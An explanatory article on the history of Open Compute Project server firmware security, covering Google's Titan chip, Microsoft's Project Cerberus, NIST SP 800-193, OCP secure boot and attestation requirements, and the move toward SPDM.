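# Open Compute Project hardware security before Caliptra: Project Cerberus, shared requirements and DC-SCM

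## The firmware problem in servers and Google's Titan chip, to 2017

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry body through which cloud companies and their suppliers share designs for data-center hardware, including cooling, racks, servers and storage. It grew out of a Facebook project to build a cheaper data center that used less power, which the company opened in Prineville, Oregon. OCP says the building cost 24% less to run than Facebook's earlier ones. In 2011 Facebook published the designs and founded OCP with Goldman Sachs, Intel, Rackspace and the engineer Andy Bechtolsheim, according to Facebook's *ELI5* (2021). Microsoft joined in 2014 and Google in 2016, according to Data Center Knowledge. Members can adopt a shared design or ignore it. *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP* (Martin, 2026) reports that OCP's October 2026 summit drew a record 15,000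 people.

From 2017, OCP's members also worked on the security problem of how a server's operator can know that nobody has altered the server's firmware. Firmware is software, stored in a hardware component, that starts the component and runs it beneath the operating system.

### How a server starts, and what a reinstallation leaves behind

Besides its main processor, a server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the board that lets operators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how the two start a machine at Google. The BMC configures the hardware and releases the processor from reset, the state in which a chip executes nothing. The processor then loads its first firmware from SPI flash, a rewritable memory chip that it reaches over a simple serial connection called the SPI bus. This boot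 firmware (BIOS on older machines, UEFI on newer ones) configures more of the hardware and then fetches a small program, the boot loader, from the disk. The boot loader loads the operating system into memory and hands control to it.

The BMC has its own firmware, and so do many other parts. A system has tens or even hundreds of programmable microcontrollers, according to Regenscheid (2017) in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The microcontrollers are in network cards, drives, and some power supplies and fans.

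An administrator who suspects an intrusion will often wipe the disk and reinstall the operating system. This replaces the boot loader and operating system, but altered boot firmware and BMC firmware survive because they are stored in flash chips on the board. Altered boot firmware also runs before the new operating system and can tamper with it as it loads. Attackers have exploited this, and in 2020 the Open Compute Project cited two pieces of firmware malware found in the wild, LoJax and MosaicRegressor.

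Bare-metal cloud services add a second route. Some providers rent out whole physical servers and give each customer direct access to the hardware. When a customer leaves, the provider cleans the machine and rents it to somebody else. If the provider cleans only the disk, anything the last customer left in the firmware flash is still there for the next one.

### Two documented cases

The security company Eclypsium tested that route on IBM's SoftLayer cloud and published the result on February 26, 2019, under the name Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a server with a Supermicro board, confirmed that the BMC had the latest available firmware, and noted the serial numbers. As a harmless marker, they flipped one bit in a comment in one of the BMC's text files and wrote the altered image to the BMC. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC. After returning the server, they placed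 new orders from a different user account until they got the same machine back. IBM had removed the extra administrator account, but the flipped bit was still there. The BMC's logs and root password had also carried over between rentals.

Software on the main processor can send commands to the BMC over channels inside the server that require no authentication, so only the BMC's own signature check can block a malicious firmware image. Eclypsium found that some BMCs did not check signatures, and flaws in others let an attacker bypass the check.

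IBM and Eclypsium disagreed about how serious this was. IBM rated the problem low in severity, arguing, as SC Media reported, that a BMC has too little processing power and memory for such attacks to be easy, and that each client's BMCs sit on a separate private network. Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium sells firmware security, and it had picked a data center with few machines of the right type so that it could get the same one back, but its argument was stronger. Separate networks stop one client's BMC from attacking another's, but they don't protect the customer who rents the altered machine next. An implant also doesn't need much computing power when the BMC can already read the host's memory and rewrite its firmware. And an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is would not need to get the same machine back. The Register (2019) quoted IBM's statement that it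 now rewrites the firmware of every BMC between customers, erases the logs and regenerates the passwords. IBM had found no sign of malicious use.

Cloudborne was a demonstration. Confirmation that attackers were exploiting BMCs came in 2025, with CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software. The BMC accepts some requests without a login when they come from its own host. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker on the network could forge a web request header so that the request appeared to come from the host, and so gain full administrative control of the BMC. The attacker could then install malware below the operating system or damage the hardware with excessive voltage. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence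 of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* record lists July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to act. CISA did not say who the attackers were or what they did, so the listing gives little indication of the scale of the exploitation.

### Secure boot, measurement and attestation

Engineers have two main ways of catching altered code, and most designs combine them. One is secure boot. The manufacturer or operator signs each piece of code with a private key, and the machine checks the signature against the matching public key, which it holds, before running the code. If the signature is missing or invalid, the code does not run. The Open Compute Project's later guide to secure boot applies this to all the rewritable firmware in a server, including the BMC's.

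Measurement records what ran but does not block anything. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or settings, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input does. In a measured start-up, as Takken (2022) described it in slides from IBM, each component is measured before it runs. Someone then has to compare the recorded values with the expected ones. The bit that Eclypsium flipped did not affect how the BMC behaved, but it would have changed the hash.

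In attestation, a device sends a signed report of its identity and measurements to a verifier, which checks the measurements and decides whether to trust the device. Google grants or denies a machine access to resources on its network depending on whether the machine's software passed verification.

If the boot firmware checks the boot loader, something else has to check the boot firmware. The root of trust is the component at the start of this chain, which everyone assumes behaves correctly. Regenscheid defines it as a component whose proper functioning is essential and whose misbehavior cannot be detected. Designers therefore keep a root of trust small, and either make its code unchangeable or verify every change to it.

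### NIST's three duties

Regenscheid's draft, numbered SP 800-193, appeared on May 30, 2017. Engineers at Intel, AMD, Microsoft, Dell and other companies contributed to it, as did the National Security Agency. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version on May 4, 2018. Earlier NIST guidelines had covered only the main processor's boot firmware. SP 800-193 applies to every device with rewritable firmware in the machine, and it recommends three things, each of which depends on its own root of trust.

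- **Protection** keeps unauthorized firmware out. It depends on a root of trust for update, which holds a public key and the code for checking signatures. Every update has to pass that check unless a person physically present at the machine authorizes it. The mechanism must also be able to refuse an older, genuine version with a known hole, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall the hole.
- **Detection** finds corruption that got through anyway. A root of trust for detection checks the firmware by signature or hash before any code outside the root runs. A successful attack on the firmware must not, by itself, defeat the detector.
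- **Recovery** puts a good copy back, from local storage or over the network, and depends on a root of trust for recovery. The draft warns against restoring the very version that the attacker broke into, since the attack may then simply repeat.

Under the draft, a machine counts as "resilient" only if all its critical devices meet all the guidelines, because losing one such device may be enough to disable the whole server permanently. Many small devices had no root of trust of their own. The draft allows a stronger device to perform the required functions for them, provided that the stronger device meets the same guidelines. A separate security chip could therefore do the checking for a BMC or a network card that could not check itself. The draft does not specify how to build such a chip.

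### Why Google did not rely on existing chips

Google had started earlier, designing its first Titan security chips in 2014, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. It presented Titan to the public at its cloud conference in 2017. That September, Google engineers McCune and Altherr (2017) explained in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* why the products on the market had not been enough, and discussed two of those products in particular.

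The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a common security chip that stores keys and measurements. It sits beside the boot path, so it cannot stop the processor from running altered code. It can withhold a key when the measurements are wrong, but an attacker can bypass it until something on the machine needs that key. It also holds only the measurements that other code sends to it, so altered code that runs first can send the expected values.

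Intel's Boot Guard checks the processor's boot firmware before it runs. McCune and Altherr mainly object that it covers too little. It works only on Intel processors, so an operator that also buys AMD or IBM machines needs a different mechanism for each, and it leaves the firmware of the BMC and the network card unchecked. They add that such features are opaque and that using them requires a business arrangement with the vendor, which shuts out small organizations and makes independent research harder.

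They were arguing for their own company's chip, Titan, but did not propose abandoning the others. In their tests, Titan worked alongside Intel's Boot Guard. With both in place, an attacker would have to defeat both, and a corrupt insider at Intel or Google could defeat only one.

### Titan's boot sequence

Titan is an interposer, a security chip wired between a processor and its flash so that every read and write passes through it. Google also connected it to the board's power and reset circuits, which lets it hold the machine still while it works. The chip itself is a modest one, a 32-bit microcontroller that draws 15 milliwatts, according to the notes that Cutress (2018), in *Hot Chips 2018*, took at a Google talk. Google's two descriptions of the sequence, from 2017 and 2025, agree on the steps:

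1. When power arrives, Titan keeps the host in reset while its own processor runs code from the boot ROM, a memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently.
2. A built-in self-test checks that nobody has tampered with Titan's memory, the ROM included.
3. The boot ROM verifies the signature on Titan's own firmware, which sits in flash on the same chip, and mixes the identity of that firmware into the chip's keys.
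4. The boot ROM loads the verified firmware.
5. Titan's firmware reads the host's boot flash and verifies the contents by public-key cryptography. The host cannot read the flash until this check succeeds.
6. Titan releases the host from reset, and the host starts from the firmware that Titan has just checked.

The boot firmware then loads the boot loader, which verifies the operating system. The "host" can be an Intel chipset, a BMC, or the microcontroller on a network card, and Google tried Titan in front of the flash for each. In some designs Titan checks only the BMC's firmware, and the BMC then checks the main processor's.

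Titan stays on the bus after start-up and verifies the signature on any new firmware before it reaches the flash. An intruder who has taken over the operating system therefore cannot install unsigned firmware. With a Titan in front of the BMC's flash, Eclypsium's altered image should have failed verification when it was written and again at the next power-on.

Google calls the resulting property first-instruction integrity, meaning that the company can identify the code a machine ran from the first instruction onward. McCune and Altherr define the first instruction as the first data that a device loads from rewritable memory. This includes data that people tend to forget, such as patches to the processor's microcode (its internal instructions) and the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, a controller inside the chipset. Titan needs only the expected contents of these regions and does not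 have to interpret them.

The property concerns where code came from and provides little information about its quality. AMI's 2025 flaw was in genuine firmware, which would have passed any signature check. At the 2018 talk, the Google speaker was asked where the next vulnerability lay and answered that software was the weakest link.

### Chip identity and repair

Titan also gives each machine an identity that software cannot copy. In the factory, the chip generates a secret from its own random-number source and burns it into fuses. Even the provisioning equipment has no access to the secret. The chip exports a public key derived from it, which Google stores in a registry. The chip can later request an identity certificate from Google's certification authority. The authority checks the request against the registry and issues a certificate only when a quorum of administrators directs it to,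 so no single employee can create a false identity.

In step three of the boot sequence, the boot ROM mixes the identity of Titan's firmware into the keys, so a chip with different firmware gets different keys. If Google finds a bug in Titan's firmware, it signs a corrected version, the chips install it, and Google issues new certificates that only patched chips can use. A chip still running the old firmware cannot derive the right keys, so it cannot pass as repaired even if an attacker controls it completely. Savagaonkar and Porter call this remediation. Google's current documentation also describes a security version number, which rises with each fix and which the chip can prove to the network.

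Remediation can't fix a flaw in the boot ROM, because the immutability that protects the code from tampering also prevents patching. SP 800-193 notes the same trade-off for any code in permanent memory.

### What the interposer cost, and what Google shared

McCune and Altherr write that "SPI was not designed to be interposed," which caused most of their difficulties. Titan needs time to decide about the data passing through it, so Google ran the bus more slowly than normal, and the first read of firmware took longer, though they do not say by how much.

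Google used an A/B scheme so that updates would not also lengthen a restart. The flash holds two copies of the firmware. The machine runs from one while Titan writes and verifies the other, and a restart switches between them. This takes roughly twice the flash space.

Network cards and other peripherals had a stricter time limit. When a server starts, the processor looks for devices on its PCIe bus (the connection for add-in cards), and a card still loading its firmware over a slow SPI bus may not be ready in time. Google's cards met the deadline, but only narrowly and with extra engineering.

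Connecting Titan to the reset circuits changed the board even more than the SPI wiring did. Nobody knew at first whether the chip would be reliable enough for production, so every board had to work with Titan absent or not interposing.

Google could bear these costs because it designs its own servers and buys them in bulk. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, however, a design for a widely used BMC chip, lists Titan among the alternatives considered but uses the BMC's built-in root of trust.

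McCune and Altherr wanted the industry to take up the idea, and OCP gave them a place to show it. Google and Rackspace had been developing an open server called Zaius around IBM's POWER9 processor. *Introducing Zaius, Google and Rackspace's open server running IBM POWER9* (Zipfel and Lippert, 2016) shared a first draft of the specification with the OCP community in October 2016. The board design that followed, with complete schematics, includes an early arrangement in which Titan authenticates the BMC's firmware, so anyone could see how to wire such a chip into a server. Google had built in a fallback for its own protection that lets the board work without Titan, and this also allows owners to install a security module of their choosing. The Titan chip itself remained Google's, so other operators who wanted the same protection needed a different chip. Microsoft's Project Cerberus addressed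 that need.

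## Microsoft's Project Cerberus, from 2017

Microsoft announced Project Cerberus on November 8, 2017, at Zettastructure, a data-center conference in London. A year earlier, at the same conference, it had introduced Project Olympus, a server design it gave to OCP half finished so other companies could shape it. By November 2017 the design was complete, and Olympus servers were running the fastest virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft presented Cerberus as the next phase of Olympus and planned to develop it in the same open way. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* (2017) likened the chip to Google's Titan.

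The first draft of the specification covered firmware on the motherboard: the processor's boot firmware, the BMC's firmware, and option ROMs, which are small programs that add-in devices run during start-up. Drives, network cards and graphics processors were to follow. Microsoft listed four threats that Cerberus would help defend against:

- insiders with administrator rights or access to the hardware
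- hackers and malware that exploit bugs in the operating system, an application or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines)
- supply-chain attacks during manufacturing, assembly or shipping
- compromised firmware binaries

In its announcement, Microsoft called Cerberus "NIST 800-193 compliant", but also described SP 800-193 as a draft on which it and Intel were still giving feedback. NIST did not publish the final version until May 2018, so the claim was a statement of intent. A specification that covered only motherboard firmware also could not have made a whole server resilient by NIST's definition.

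### Checking the flash

Like Titan, the Cerberus chip is an interposer. It compares the contents of the flash with a Platform Firmware Manifest, a signed file that lists the firmware versions a processor may run. *Project Cerberus* (Weimer and Hamdy, 2021), a specification by two Microsoft engineers, defines the format. For each allowed version, the manifest gives the location of the version name in flash, the regions that hold code, and the expected hash of that code.

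An operator can therefore withdraw a firmware version by issuing a new manifest without it. Manifest version numbers can only increase, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old manifest. Withdrawing a version helps with flaws in genuine firmware, like the one in AMI's BMC software, because the chip would reject any version missing from its manifest.

A server with Cerberus starts in this order:

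1. The Cerberus chip starts first, from its own verified firmware.
2. In the simplest configuration, the chip holds the processor in reset. Some boards instead let the processor run without access to its flash and reset it after the check.
3. The chip reads the version name from the flash and finds the matching entry in the manifest.
4. It hashes the code regions listed in that entry and compares the results with the expected hashes.
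5. If they match, the chip releases the processor, which loads its firmware.
6. The chip stays on the bus and filters later accesses to the flash, so that software on the server cannot overwrite protected firmware.

After an update, the chip hashes every listed image and confirms that all unused flash contains a fixed filler value, so no extra code can be hidden there. On an ordinary start, it skips the filler check and any images that already-verified firmware will load later.

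Some of the flash has to stay writable because firmware stores its settings there, so the chip cannot compare those regions with a fixed hash. The manifest only specifies whether to leave each region alone, restore it from a backup or erase it when an update fails the check. A BMC would normally store its accounts with its other settings, so the hash check would probably not have revealed the extra administrator account in the Cloudborne test.

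Cerberus also covers updates and recovery. A guide for firmware developers, also titled *Project Cerberus*, describes three areas of flash. The processor runs from the active area, new firmware goes into a staging area, and a recovery area holds a good copy. The Cerberus chip verifies new firmware before it replaces the active copy, and verifies the recovery copy before restoring it. On boards with two flash chips, Cerberus controls which one the processor can reach. It can start a recovery when a watchdog timer, which detects a stalled processor, runs out.

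### Two tiers of roots of trust

One chip on the motherboard cannot sit in front of every flash memory in a server, so Cerberus has two tiers. The platform root of trust (PA-RoT) is responsible for the whole server. Each network card, drive or other device with its own firmware has a component root of trust (AC-RoT), which checks that firmware and reports to the PA-RoT.

To give each device an identity that others can verify, Cerberus uses the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an architecture from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that also wrote the TPM specification. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* describes DICE as designed for embedded devices that lack a full TPM. When a DICE device starts, it combines a unique secret it holds with a hash of the first firmware it loads, then derives keys from the result. As with Titan, altered firmware therefore results in different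 keys.

The platform root of trust uses two more files. The Platform Configuration Data lists the components in a given server model and how to reach them. The Component Firmware Manifest lists the measurements that each type of component may report. The manifest can require an exact hash or set a rule for the underlying data, such as a minimum version number.

In many servers, the messages between the two tiers pass through the BMC, which may be under attack. An altered BMC could block a component's report but could not forge one, because the component signs its reports.

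### Five measurement registers

A Cerberus device keeps its measurements in up to five Platform Measurement Registers, numbered PMR0 to PMR4. They work like the registers in a TPM. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register, which means combining the old value with new data and hashing the result:

PMRnew = HASH(PMRold || Data)

The symbol || joins the two values end to end. If a register starts at zero and the chip measures A and then B, the register holds HASH(HASH(0 || A) || B). Measuring B first would give a different value, and no later measurement can cancel an earlier one. A single register can therefore represent a long list of measurements in a fixed order.

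Only PMR0 is mandatory. Weimer and Hamdy recommend the following use for a chip that guards another processor's flash:

- **PMR0** covers the Cerberus chip itself: its firmware, the keys for its secure boot, and the counters that prevent a return to older versions.
- **PMR1 and PMR2** cover the manifests in use and the results of checking the processor's firmware.
- **PMR3 and PMR4** are available to the processor, which can add measurements of its own, as it would with a TPM.

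The device can also log the individual measurements. A verifier can recalculate a register's value from the log and find which entry caused a mismatch.

### Certificates and the challenge

A verifier checks a device's certificates before requesting any measurements. It asks for the hash of every certificate in the device's chain to see whether the chain has changed since the last check. It then fetches any certificates it has not already stored, confirms that it trusts the authority at the top of the chain, and checks each certificate's signature against the certificate above it. If any step fails, the verifier rejects the device.

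Next, the verifier sends a Challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The device returns the value of PMR0 with a signature covering both that value and the nonce. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the ones it allows. Without a fresh nonce, an attacker could record a response from before the attack and replay it afterwards. A separate request, Get PMR, returns the other registers with the same protection.

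### Message Unseal

Cerberus offers a second method, Message Unseal, for cases where the verifier holds a secret that the server needs in order to work. The verifier encrypts the secret so that the server can recover it only if its Cerberus chip has the expected measurements:

1. The verifier checks the chip's certificates and decides which register values it expects.
2. It creates a random seed that only it and the chip can compute. With elliptic-curve cryptography, it combines a new random key pair with the chip's public key. With RSA, it encrypts a random number to the chip's public key.
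3. It derives two 256-bit keys from the seed, one for encryption and one for signing.
4. It encrypts the secret with the encryption key and writes a sealing policy, which lists the five expected register values. A zero means that the register does not matter.
5. It computes HMAC(signing key, ciphertext || sealing policy). An HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can produce without the key.
6. It sends the server the ciphertext, the policy, the HMAC, and the data from which the chip can recover the seed.
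7. The server passes all four to the chip, which derives the same two keys, checks the HMAC and compares its registers with the policy. If everything matches, the chip returns the encryption key, and the server decrypts the secret.

The verifier has to know the exact register values in advance, because the policy can't express a range. If the policy contains zeros for PMR1 and PMR2, the chip will release the key even if the server's firmware failed its check.

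The server may use the key and the secret only once. The chip can return the key unencrypted, so an attacker listening on the board's wiring could copy it. The chip also returns the same key every time it receives the same package, as long as its registers still match. It does not check who sent the package or count the requests. An attacker who saved the package could therefore recover the secret later. The secret would be useless if it had already served its purpose, but a long-lived disk password would still let the attacker read the disk.

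### An unapproved BMC image

Suppose an attacker has administrator rights on a server whose BMC flash sits behind a Cerberus chip. The manifest allows BMC firmware versions 2.1 and 2.2. The attacker alters a copy of version 2.2, keeps its version name, and sends the image to the BMC over one of the server's internal channels.

The image goes into the staging area. The chip reads the name "2.2" and hashes the code, but the hash does not match the manifest, so the image fails. If the attacker had left the approved code alone and put the malicious code in unused flash, the filler check would have detected it.

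The chip's next step depends on a policy setting. Under the active policy, it prevents the BMC from starting the failed firmware and can restore a good copy. Under the passive policy, it records the failure in its measurements but lets the BMC start. The passive policy gives less protection, but it keeps a mistake in a manifest from disabling a working server.

Under the passive policy, the failure changes PMR1 or PMR2, depending on where the designer records BMC results. PMR0 stays the same because nobody has altered the Cerberus chip's own firmware. A verifier that sends only a Challenge would therefore receive a correct answer and miss the attack. To detect it, the verifier has to request the other registers too, or include them in a sealing policy.

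In Azure, the Host Attestation Service makes this decision. Every Cerberus chip has a certificate chain that leads to Microsoft's certificate authority. The service validates the chip's measurements and admits only trusted servers to the fleet, so it should keep customers' work off the altered machine. With the passive policy, though, the attacker would still control the rejected server's BMC and could try to reach other machines from it.

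Cerberus gives weaker protection against an attacker with physical access to the board. After Cerberus checks the firmware, the processor still reads it over exposed wiring, where an attacker could substitute other code. According to the developers' guide, one difference between Cerberus and Intel's Boot Guard is that Boot Guard, which checks firmware from inside the processor, can mitigate attacks on this wiring. In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* (2022), Russinovich credited Cerberus with keeping malware from persisting in Azure's BMCs, but said that restricting administrators with physical access required BMCs that could establish secure links to an external root of trust. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nuvoton had designed such a BMC, called Hydra.

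Cerberus therefore only partly protected against insiders with access to the hardware, the first threat on Microsoft's 2017 list. Microsoft also said in 2017 that Cerberus defended against supply-chain attacks, but in its Azure documentation it now claims a defense against only "certain types" of them.

### What Microsoft delivered

At OCP's summit in March 2018, Microsoft (2018) said it was "on the verge of contributing the hardware implementation". Vaid (2018), who ran Azure's hardware infrastructure, presented slides there showing a "Cerberus Riser Card", a small plug-in board. But in *Securing the Boot Process*, written in October 2019 or later, Frazelle reported that Microsoft had opened only the specifications.

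The public repository of Project Cerberus (2020) received its first source code on March 2, 2020. That May, *Accelerating open source and hardware innovation to meet data and security demands* (Vaid, 2020) announced the release of the firmware source, tools, and platform and reference architectures, but did not list a chip or board layout.

The code was probably more useful to other companies than a board design would have been. Most of it does not depend on a particular chip, so a manufacturer can adapt it to a security microcontroller it already buys. It also works for devices that have no secure boot of their own.

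Vaid named Intel, AMD, Broadcom, Nuvoton, Mellanox and NXP as partners and expected products with Cerberus to reach the market in 2020. This list is weak evidence of adoption, since a company can contribute to a specification without selling anything that uses it. The evidence is firmer for AMI, the BMC software supplier, which was testing an extension of the Cerberus code by 2024.

Outside users also had to deal with choices that suited Microsoft. The protocol required messages to use MCTP, a standard for management traffic between components, and to carry a vendor number specific to Microsoft. The Open Compute Project's *Transport_Agnosticism* (2021), a proposed change to the protocol, described this as a limitation for anyone who wanted to use a different connection. The first draft of Weimer and Hamdy's specification is dated October 2018, but Weimer submitted the specification to OCP's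 public repository only in November 2021. In February 2022 he added support for querying components through SPDM, an industry protocol for the same purpose.

### Locking a server in transit

Cerberus checks a server's firmware but not the person who switches the server on, so somebody who intercepts a shipment can start the machine and try to tamper with it. *The PIT-Cerberus Framework* (2024), by Podder, Sovereign and colleagues at Colorado State University and AMI, adds a lock for this case. "PIT" stands for protection in transit.

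Before shipping, the manufacturer stores a registration number in the security chip, and the chip and the manufacturer's server agree on a secret key. The chip then keeps the machine from starting. When the machine arrives, the buyer logs in to the manufacturer's server and asks to unlock the machine. The server sends the encrypted registration number to the chip, which checks it, generates a one-time password and sends the password back encrypted. The server emails the encrypted password to the buyer, who enters it on the machine. If the chip decrypts it to the right value, the normal firmware check and start-up follow.

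Podder and colleagues tested this on two virtual Linux servers, one of which stood in for the security chip. The lock and unlock worked, and the machine stayed locked after a lost connection, a wrong registration number or a wrong password. The tests show that the protocol works as designed, but give little evidence of how it would perform on a real board. The chip would also need its own route to the internet, since the rest of the machine is still off.

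The email is a weak point because the buyer enters the password in its encrypted form. A thief who had the machine and could read the buyer's email could unlock the machine without decrypting anything. Podder and colleagues assume that only the buyer can read the message. They also exclude physical tampering, such as replacing the security chip, and suggest tamper-proof seals to guard against it. Cerberus would already reject an unapproved firmware image at the first start, so the lock probably helps most against changes that the manifest does not cover, such as altered settings.

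### Cerberus in 2026

Azure still uses Cerberus to decide which servers may join its fleet, and Microsoft has reused the Cerberus code in a newer chip, a hardware security module (HSM) that sits inside the server. An HSM stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so other software never handles them. Cloud customers normally reach one over the network, which adds delay to every operation. *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware*, an open-source release from Microsoft, contains the new chip's code. Microsoft plans to install the chip in every new server in its data centers.

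The firmware builds on Project Cerberus. One processor in the chip runs the root-of-trust code, which handles secure boot and attestation. A second performs the cryptography and manages the keys, and three others move data between the HSM and the server. The root of trust is now part of the chip whose firmware it checks, so it does not have to intercept traffic to another processor's flash. Weimer and Hamdy's specification already allowed for this arrangement as an "intrinsic" root of trust.

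## The OCP Security Project's shared requirements, from 2018

Google kept its Titan chip to itself, and Microsoft had designed Cerberus around its own servers. A company buying network cards from several suppliers still had no common way to specify how each card should protect its firmware. The OCP Security Project, a group of OCP members that has worked since 2018, wrote requirements for what a device must do but left the choice of chip to the device's manufacturer. OCP's *Platform Security Overview* (2021), a draft edited by engineers at Google and NVIDIA, accepts a separate chip such as Titan or Cerberus, a root of trust built into another chip, or a combination of the two.

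The group kept Cerberus's two tiers of platform and component roots of trust, and took its aims from SP 800-193.

In November 2020, the Open Compute Project (2020) announced version 1.0 of three documents, on secure boot, attestation and threats. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft edited the secure boot document, Elaine Palmer of IBM edited the attestation document, and Yigal Edery of the chip company Kameleon edited the threat document. Engineers from Google, Facebook, Intel and the chipmaker Broadcom also contributed. Four suppliers, including the BMC chipmaker ASPEED, announced plans to support the specifications.

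### Which attacks the requirements cover

The Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats v1.0* (2020) lists attacks and a defense against each. It treats firmware as the main thing to protect. It covers attackers who can run software on the server and some who have physical access to it, such as a person who clips a device onto the flash chip and rewrites its contents. It assumes that nobody modifies the circuit board and that the factory that gives each chip its identity is secure.

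Version 1.0 does not cover hardware bugs, most supply-chain attacks, or attacks on running software that do not alter the stored firmware. It leaves attacks on the traffic between chips for future work, although the secure boot rules deal with one of them.

The list includes flaws in the root of trust itself. The only defenses it lists against them are good development practice and the ability to install a patch, which are weak protection for the component that all the others depend on.

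### The secure boot rules

The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* sets these rules for any device with rewritable firmware:

- The first code to run must be unchangeable, for example because the factory fixed it in ROM. It must verify the next stage at every start, and no unverified code may run before then.
- Hashes must use SHA-384 or something stronger. Signatures must use RSA with a key of at least 3,072 bits, or ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves, with at least 384 bits.
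- The owner must be able to revoke a signing key, in case somebody steals the private half. The device must always keep one valid key.
- The device must refuse to run older firmware, even if the signature is valid.
- A new owner must be able to take complete control of the device, for example by replacing the supplier's keys.
- Manufacturers may not keep master unlock keys, backdoor keys or recovery keys.

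A failed check must not leave the device permanently unusable, but recovery firmware must pass the same signature check as any other firmware. Cerberus's passive policy, which lets a BMC start firmware that has failed verification, does not appear to meet these rules.

Transfer of ownership conflicts to some extent with the other requirements. If the next owner can replace the keys, an intruder may try to do the same and lock the real owner out. The document therefore asks designers to ensure that an attacker who exploits a firmware bug cannot install a new key and revoke the current one. On devices that require signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, neither signature may override the other.

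### A worked example with fuses and a public key

Suppose the maker of a network card signs its boot loader with a 3,072-bit RSA key. The card then starts like this:

1. In the factory, the maker hashes the public key with SHA-384 and burns the result into one-time fuses on the chip. The hash takes up about an eighth of the space that the key would.
2. When the card receives power, the code in its ROM copies the public key, the boot loader and the signature from flash into memory inside the chip. No external port may have access to that memory during the check.
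3. The ROM code hashes the copied public key and compares the result with the fuses.
4. If they match, the ROM code hashes the copied boot loader and uses the public key to verify the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the copied boot loader. If a check fails, the ROM code looks for another copy of the firmware, logs the failure and tries to recover.

Altering the boot loader invalidates its signature. An attacker could sign the altered version with a different key and put the matching public key in flash, but the hash of that key would not match the hash in the fuses.

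Copying the code into internal memory before checking it prevents a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. If the chip checked the boot loader in flash and then read it again to run it, an attacker with access to the wiring could supply the genuine version for the first read and an altered one for the second. With a copy in internal memory, the chip runs exactly the bytes it checked. An interposer such as Cerberus cannot guarantee this because the wiring is exposed. A device with too little memory for the whole image has to load it in pieces and verify each piece before running it.

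The document recommends one more layer of keys. The key in the fuses signs only a key manifest, which is a list of other keys, and those keys sign the firmware. The maker can then store the private half of the fused key offline and use it rarely. If someone steals a firmware key, the maker issues a new manifest.

The maker withdraws the old manifest by giving the new manifest an identification number one higher than the number recorded in the chip. After verifying the firmware, the ROM code burns the next fuse to record the higher number. The maker also has to update the recovery copy, or it may fail when the card needs it.

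### Three arrangements for attestation

Secure boot protects each device separately, but the server's operator still needs to know what every device is running. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) gives each device two key pairs. The identity key stays the same and works like a serial number that nobody can copy. The attestation key signs measurements, and the owner can replace it. A certificate signed with the identity key links the two.

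The identity key normally comes from a secret unique to the device. The document recommends that the device generate this secret itself, so that the secret never leaves the chip. Manufacturers often prefer to generate it on separate equipment, which is faster and allows better tests of randomness. The document permits this but requires the manufacturer to disclose which method it used.

The 2021 overview describes three ways to collect the measurements.

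| Arrangement | How it works | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Before devices start | The platform root of trust holds each device in reset until it has obtained the device's measurements. It can keep a device in reset if they break the operator's policy. | The devices can answer while in reset, and the root of trust can control their reset lines. |
| Aggregated after start | The platform root of trust collects measurements from running devices. It judges them itself or sends them to an outside verifier. | Some devices cannot answer while in reset, or the operator wants a simpler start-up. |
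| Relayed by an untrusted BMC | An outside verifier sends challenges through the BMC and checks each device's signed reply. | No component is both trustworthy enough to collect the measurements and connected to every device. |

Checking a card before startup gives the strongest protection, because an altered card can be stopped before it attacks the rest of the server. This approach also demands the most from suppliers. Under the attestation document, devices should report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power, even if the server is holding their main data connection in reset.

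If aggregation happens after devices start, an altered device will already be running before it is checked. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the server out of production until the check is complete.

In the relayed arrangement, the devices' signatures let an operator use an untrusted BMC, as long as it can reach every device.

### SPDM and the Cerberus protocol

The attestation document allowed these exchanges to use either the Cerberus protocol or the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which follows much the same steps. The standards body DMTF had issued SPDM version 1.0.0 in December 2019. OCP made the reply to a challenge compulsory, although it was optional in SPDM.

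Because the document allowed both protocols, Cerberus devices could qualify, but a server and a card could both comply and still be unable to communicate. OCP gradually moved toward SPDM. In *Setting the Security Standard for OCP Hardware*, Lagar-Cavilla (2022) advised makers of storage drives to use SPDM 1.2 or later and not "reinvent the wheel". Lagar-Cavilla, a Google engineer, represented the Security Project on one of OCP's steering committees. Version 1.1 of the attestation document, from June 2023, made SPDM 1.2 the minimum for devices that use SPDM. A Microsoft engineer led that revision, which still permitted Cerberus messages.

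*Addressing Note on Attestation of System Components* (fdamato, 2026), a further revision proposed by an engineer at AMD in January 2026, would delete the Cerberus option and keep SPDM. Kelly, who had edited the secure boot document for Microsoft, had asked for Cerberus to be replaced.

Under the proposal, devices would report their measurements in an Entity Attestation Token, a signed message in a standard format. A verifier could obtain the token through SPDM's existing request for measurements or through a new command, GET_EAT. In the Open Compute Project's draft of that command, the verifier sends a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, and the device returns a token containing the same nonce.

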